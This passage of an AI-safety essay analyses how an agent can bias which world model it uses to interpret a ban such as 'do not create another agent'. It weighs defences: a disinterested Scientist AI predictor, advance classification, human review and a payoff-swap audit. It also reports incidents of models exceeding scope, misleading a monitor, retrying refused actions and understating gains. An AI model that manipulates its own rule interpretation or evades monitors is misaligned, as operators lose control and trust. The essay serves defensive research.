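The legal approach, which decides against the interested party, gives a different result from the worst-case rule when the agent gains from finding a violation. The auditing program described earlier earns a bonus for each violation, so it has an incentive to count two agents. The worst-case rule also counts two, because some model forbids the act, but the legal approach makes the program count one. The legal approach therefore corrects for a motive to find violations as well as a motive to be permissive, while the worst-case rule corrects only for the second. The worst-case rule may still be the better choice if the harm from a missed violation is severe.

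The precedent has weaknesses. Courts have struggled to explain why they follow the doctrine, and Horton reports that states have begun to abandon its strict form. An agent's interest can also be harder to identify than a drafter's. The earlier comparison of values with and without the ban would reveal that interest, but only if someone other than the agent estimates the values. A program that wanted the second process could understate its gain, or arrange for the gain to go to a successor, and then claim to have no stake in the answer.

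## Keeping the goal away from the choice

Every rule for handling ties needs inputs, and an agent that supplies them can steer the result. It can work harder to compress the permissive model, leave a strict model off the list, or understate what it stands to gain. Designers could have a separate system build the model, or settle the classification before anyone knows what it is worth. They could also send tied cases to people, or write the restriction so that it applies the same way under all equivalent models.

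### A modeller with no stake in the act

The most developed plan for a separate modeller is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). A world model generates causal theories to explain the data and gives each a probability. An inference machine then uses the theories to estimate how likely an answer to a question is, and keeps no memory between questions. Neither part chooses actions. Under the paper's definition, a system is goal-directed if it breaks a prior symmetry by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier that only learns to fit its data has no goal in this sense, but one that gives double weight to one class does. An agent that picks the profitable model when models are exactly tied also breaks a symmetry, since its gain is the only reason to prefer that model.

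With this design, the program in the linked-process case would still plan its own work, but it would have to query the predictor to determine whether a process on a second machine counts as another agent. The program earns 4 units more if the answer is no. The predictor earns nothing either way, so its training doesn't push it towards "no".

Bengio and colleagues turned the idea into formal requirements in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers may not reward or select versions of it based on what happens after people use its answers. Formally, the researchers consider swapping possible futures that share the same past and have the same prior probability. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its counterpart under the swap the same way.

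One of their examples involves predictions that make themselves true. A marker moves one step left or right at a time, and its chance of moving right equals whatever chance the predictor announces, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every announcement in this range is accurate, so accuracy can't decide between them. A predictor could steer the marker to position 10 by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of 10 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right, and it would never be wrong. Let $b(z)$ be the announced chance at position $z$, minus one half. If the prior treats left and right alike, a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

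$$b(-z)=-b(z)$$

The predictor that steers towards 10 fails this test because it pushes right at both 5 and −5, but one that steers towards 0 passes because swapping left and right leaves 0 where it is. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the test.

These self-fulfilling predictions are tied, and the design doesn't let the predictor break the tie. Separate code picks which prediction to release, using criteria that people have written and audited, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. For tied world models, the predictor relies on its prior, which favours short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model in which mass in kilograms causes mass in pounds and another in which pounds cause kilograms. No data can distinguish the two, so the prior determines their weights. What the program stands to gain can't affect those weights, but they still depend on the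 language chosen for the descriptions. The safety argument also doesn't cover someone engineering the prior or the data to steer the result.

The predictor may not be able to accept the question "is this process another agent?", because it handles only statements that are definitely true or false. Its developers would turn "red is the best colour" into a record of who prefers red. If there is no fact about how many agents the linked processes make up, the question needs similar treatment. The program could instead ask whether the operators would call the process another agent if they saw the logs. That question is more likely to have an answer and is closer to what the ban depends on.

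The main theorem of the safety argument bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

If we group all possible predictors by their training score, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot must misjudge 100 turns of conversation for each of 100 users to cause harm. If each error independently has a 1% chance, all 10,000 occur with probability $10^{-20{,}000}$. (The theorem doesn't assume independence.) The linked process needs only one error, which has a 1% chance on the same assumption. Rarity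 gives little protection in that case, so the design has to rely on keeping the program's gain out of training.

### Does training for usefulness bring the goal back?

LawZero, a nonprofit developing Scientist AI, argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that training a model to please people makes it "care" about the consequences of its outputs. Whether training it to be useful has the same effect depends on how developers measure usefulness. A score for how well customers' jobs turn out contains information about the program's gain, but a score for accuracy on a fixed set of questions does not.

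Suppose two predictors differ only in how they count agents. A company that keeps the one with more satisfied customers will select the permissive one, just as an agent does when it picks a successor by test score. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by requiring that deployment results never influence which later predictors are selected. A research group could follow that requirement, but a company that sells predictors would struggle to, because its customers also choose which ones stay in use.

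The goal can also re-enter through the questions users ask. The 2025 proposal warns that a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then carrying out the answers. A program under a ban could ask the same question twenty ways and act on the most favourable answer. The predictor can't detect this because it keeps no memory between questions, which its designers value because it makes long-term scheming harder. The surrounding code would have to log the questions and treat rewordings as a single request.

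According to *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the design rests on a bet that understanding can be separated from preference over how the world unfolds. This is harder for categories than for forecasts, because people often draw category boundaries to suit a purpose, as biologists do with species. A predictor without purposes therefore has to take its boundaries from somebody who has them. The operators should supply the boundaries used to interpret a ban.

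Scientist AI is still mostly a plan. The safety argument requires developers to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true" throughout the training data, but it doesn't include a finished algorithm for doing so. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions and describes agentic extensions as current research. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale. The 2025 proposal included a short-term plan to fine-tune an existing frontier model as a guardrail. This would be quicker, but such models have usually already been trained on human approval, so they don't start out disinterested.

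### Classifying acts before the payoffs are known

Scientists face a similar problem when they choose how to analyse data they have already seen. If a researcher tests a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of finding at least one "effect" is $1-0.95^{20}\approx64\%$. Preregistration reduces this to 5% by having the researcher publicly name one outcome before the data come in. Operators could likewise record which acts a ban covers before anyone knows what those acts will be worth.

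A researcher can't tell in advance which outcome will look favourable, but an agent can tell which classification favours it without knowing any payoffs, because permission to do something it turns out not to want never hurts it. An agent that uses its ban as a filter would therefore classify every borderline act as permitted, however early the operators asked it to classify them. Hiding the payoffs prevents a biased choice only if the classifier also loses something by permitting too much, as the operators do. The operators could instead give the agent a quota, such as forbidding five of ten borderline acts. Without knowing the payoffs, the agent couldn't save the prohibitions for the acts it wanted least, but the correct number to forbid might be two or nine.

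Advance classification might have prevented some of the 2026 security incidents. According to Anthropic, none of the prompts in its four incidents stated which systems were in scope. A list of permitted addresses would have made it hard for Opus 4.7 to treat a real company with a similar name as part of the exercise.

The operators should keep such a list outside the agent's working record, because reminders of the scope in that record became much less effective on Mythos 5 within a few turns. A separate program that checks every act against the list would not have this problem.

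No list covers every case. Researchers who meet a surprise can depart from their preregistered plan and report the change, and readers can then trust the result less. But if an agent has already launched a process, reporting the change afterward would be too late. The list therefore needs a default for cases it omits, such as forbidding them until the operators decide.

The list also has to apply to the agent's successors, or the agent could build one with a looser classification. But which programs count as successors may again depend on the world model. Operators can avoid this problem by checking any process that uses the agent's credentials, budget or files. These checks still don't cover outside help, since an agent could persuade a stranger to run a program on the stranger's own machine.

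A binding list preserves mistakes too, so operators need a way to amend it. They could delay each amendment until the current job ends, so that nobody can change a classification to rescue that job. The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution similarly delays any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next election of representatives.

### When to ask people

Suppose an act gains $g$, has probability $p$ of breaking the restriction, and costs $\delta$ if it does. Asking costs $k$ in time and attention. If people always answer correctly, acting without asking is worth $g-p\delta$, refraining is worth 0, and asking is worth $(1-p)g-k$. Asking is therefore the best option when

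$$k<\min\{(1-p)g,\;p(\delta-g)\}$$

For the linked process, with even odds, a gain of 4 and a penalty of 100, asking is worthwhile if it costs less than 2 units. If people instead give the wrong answer with probability $e$, the value of asking becomes

$$(1-p)(1-e)g-p\,e(\delta-g)-k$$

If reviewers are wrong 2% of the time, the program should give up at most 1 unit to ask them, instead of 2. At 4%, asking is no better than refraining, even if the program gives up nothing to ask. Reviewers who handle hundreds of requests a day could easily make that many mistakes.

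People can settle some ties better than others. The operators can decide whether their ban covers linked processes, because they wrote it. In the treatment case, they know no more about the patients' hidden trait than the agent does. They can decide whether to allow the risk, but allowing it doesn't make the treatment safer.

An agent with an interest in the answer can also avoid asking. If asking carries a penalty of 1 unit and people make no mistakes, the program should ask whenever $p$, the chance of a violation, is between about 1% and 75%. If it convinces itself that $p$ is only 0.5%, it can act without asking. And if it has adopted the one-agent model, it may not recognise a tie. Something outside the agent therefore has to decide when to consult people.

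Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has a mode in which a classifier checks proposed actions against a set of rules, and the tool asks the user after three refusals in a row. When Anthropic tried the classifier on the records of three incidents, it refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's record looked too much like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier is instructed not to block. In a few replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a refusal by trying a similar action, which was also refused, so a person would probably have become involved.

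How the agent describes an act can also affect whether operators approve it. "May I extend my process to a second machine?" and "May I start another agent on a second machine?" describe the same act, but operators might approve the first request and reject the second. They need to know which machines and permissions are involved and what each process would do if somebody disconnected the machines. They should also see the result under each model and an independent estimate of how much the agent would gain.

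Hiding the agent's reasoning from reviewers can help or hurt. Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors. But the same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if that model hadn't described the harm in its reasoning, because the actions and their results alone raised no alarm. Reviewers could judge the actions first, then read the reasoning, and stop the agent if either concerns them.

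### Restating the restriction in observable terms

Operators could replace "do not create another agent" with a rule that names machines by address, such as "do not start a process on any other machine". That rule forbids the same actions under every equivalent model, so the agent would gain nothing by choosing one model over another.

The new rule covers different acts, though. It forbids a harmless backup process on another machine but allows a second, independent program on the same one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* illustrates this kind of mismatch with a probably untrue story about a nail factory. The factory made tiny, useless nails when it had a quota for the number of nails, then huge, useless ones when the quota changed to weight. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

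Even a small mismatch matters when an agent searches for the most profitable act. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible acts would create another agent, and the observable rule blocks 95 of those and nothing else. An agent choosing at random from the remaining 905 would violate the original ban about 0.6% of the time. If the five missed acts are the most profitable, an agent that chooses the most profitable act available will violate it every time.

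The loss is greater when the real concern is something nobody can observe. The earlier trial, with survival rates of 21% and 49%, fits both a drug that kills nobody and one that kills many patients while saving more. However it is worded, a rule based only on the trial's results must treat both cases the same way, so it either risks killing patients or gives up the drug's benefit.

Better measurement can sometimes help keep an agent's goal from influencing its choice of ontology. If doctors develop a test for the hidden trait, the rule can refer to the test result, ideally one recorded by someone other than the agent. There is no corresponding test for where an agent ends. But if the operators banned new agents because they can supervise only one process at a time, they can limit the number of processes instead.

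### An audit that exchanges the payoffs

An auditor can check whether an agent's goal is influencing its choice of model by swapping the payoffs while keeping the evidence the same. The test needs two equivalent models that each permit a different profitable act. Suppose two linked processes are already running, and the ban on creating another agent still applies. The program can start a third linked process or cut the link between the existing two. If the linked processes form one agent, adding a process enlarges that agent, but cutting the link splits it into two. If each process is already an agent, adding a process creates another one, but cutting the link doesn't.

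| Act | One-agent model | Two-agent model | Payoff in version A | Payoff in version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a third linked process | Permitted | Forbidden | 14 | 10 |
| Cut the link | Forbidden | Permitted | 10 | 14 |

The auditor runs 200 fresh copies of the program, randomly assigns 100 to each version, and records which model each copy uses to apply the ban. If 70 copies use the one-agent model in version A and 40 do in version B, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 43 points.

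The result also gives an estimate of $\alpha$, the weight on value in the earlier scoring formula. Assume that the program's odds of choosing a model are proportional to $e^{S}$, where $S$ is the model's score. Between the two versions, the one-agent model's advantage changes from +4 to −4, a difference of 8 units, so

$$\alpha\approx\frac{\ln(70/30)-\ln(40/60)}{8}\approx0.16$$

A gain of 4 units would therefore offset only about 0.6 nats of evidence. Such a bias would be hard to detect in a test where the evidence strongly favors one model. The design also separates the bias from any built-in preference, such as one for simpler models. In this example, the program would choose the one-agent model about 55% of the time if the payoffs were equal.

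The two models must give the same predictions for every act available in the test, including cutting the link. The auditor should set the payoffs by a visible random draw, because otherwise a high payoff might be evidence that the operators approve of the act. The auditor should also swap the payoffs with the ban removed. If the choice of model shifts as much as it did under the ban, the program may be choosing whichever model helps it plan the more profitable act. The auditor should also assign a model to some copies of the program. If these copies take the more profitable act even when their assigned model forbids it, the program doesn't need to choose its model to get around the ban.

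If the program passes these controls and its choice still follows the payoffs, its goal is influencing which model it uses to apply the ban. We wouldn't know from this result whether the program deliberately compared the models by value, searched until it found one that permitted the act, or learned the habit in training. We also wouldn't know how often ties arise in ordinary use.

A null result is harder to interpret. If 55 copies choose the one-agent model in version A and 53 in version B, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +16 points, so there could still be a sizeable bias. The auditor would need about 390 copies per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. A null result might also occur because the payoffs are too small to matter or because the program recognises the test.

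Swapping payoffs during a test also can't reveal a preference fixed by earlier rewards. If training has taught a network to count linked processes as one agent, it may do so in both versions of the test. The auditor would then have to train two copies from the same starting point, swapping the payoffs for one of them, and compare how they classify the same new cases.

Some recent experiments use parts of this design. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B the same maths problems with different incentives. One prompt promised praise for caution, and the other promised praise for confident, concise answers. At high reasoning effort, accuracy was 79% with the first prompt and 67% with the second, over 24 runs each. This three-answer difference could easily be chance, and there was no difference at medium effort. The problems also had correct answers, so the model wasn't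 choosing between equally supported conclusions.

Mirtaheri and Belkin asked each question with a hint towards each possible answer in turn. This resembles exchanging payoffs, but the hints carried no reward. Anthropic's replays kept the task the same and changed the evidence, which is the reverse of this audit. The swapped futures in the safety argument for Scientist AI are, in theory, the closest to the audit. Bengio and colleagues don't regard them as a practical test of a finished system, because a tester would first have to find a suitable swap. The audit's design provides one, but only for the pair of models the auditor has built.
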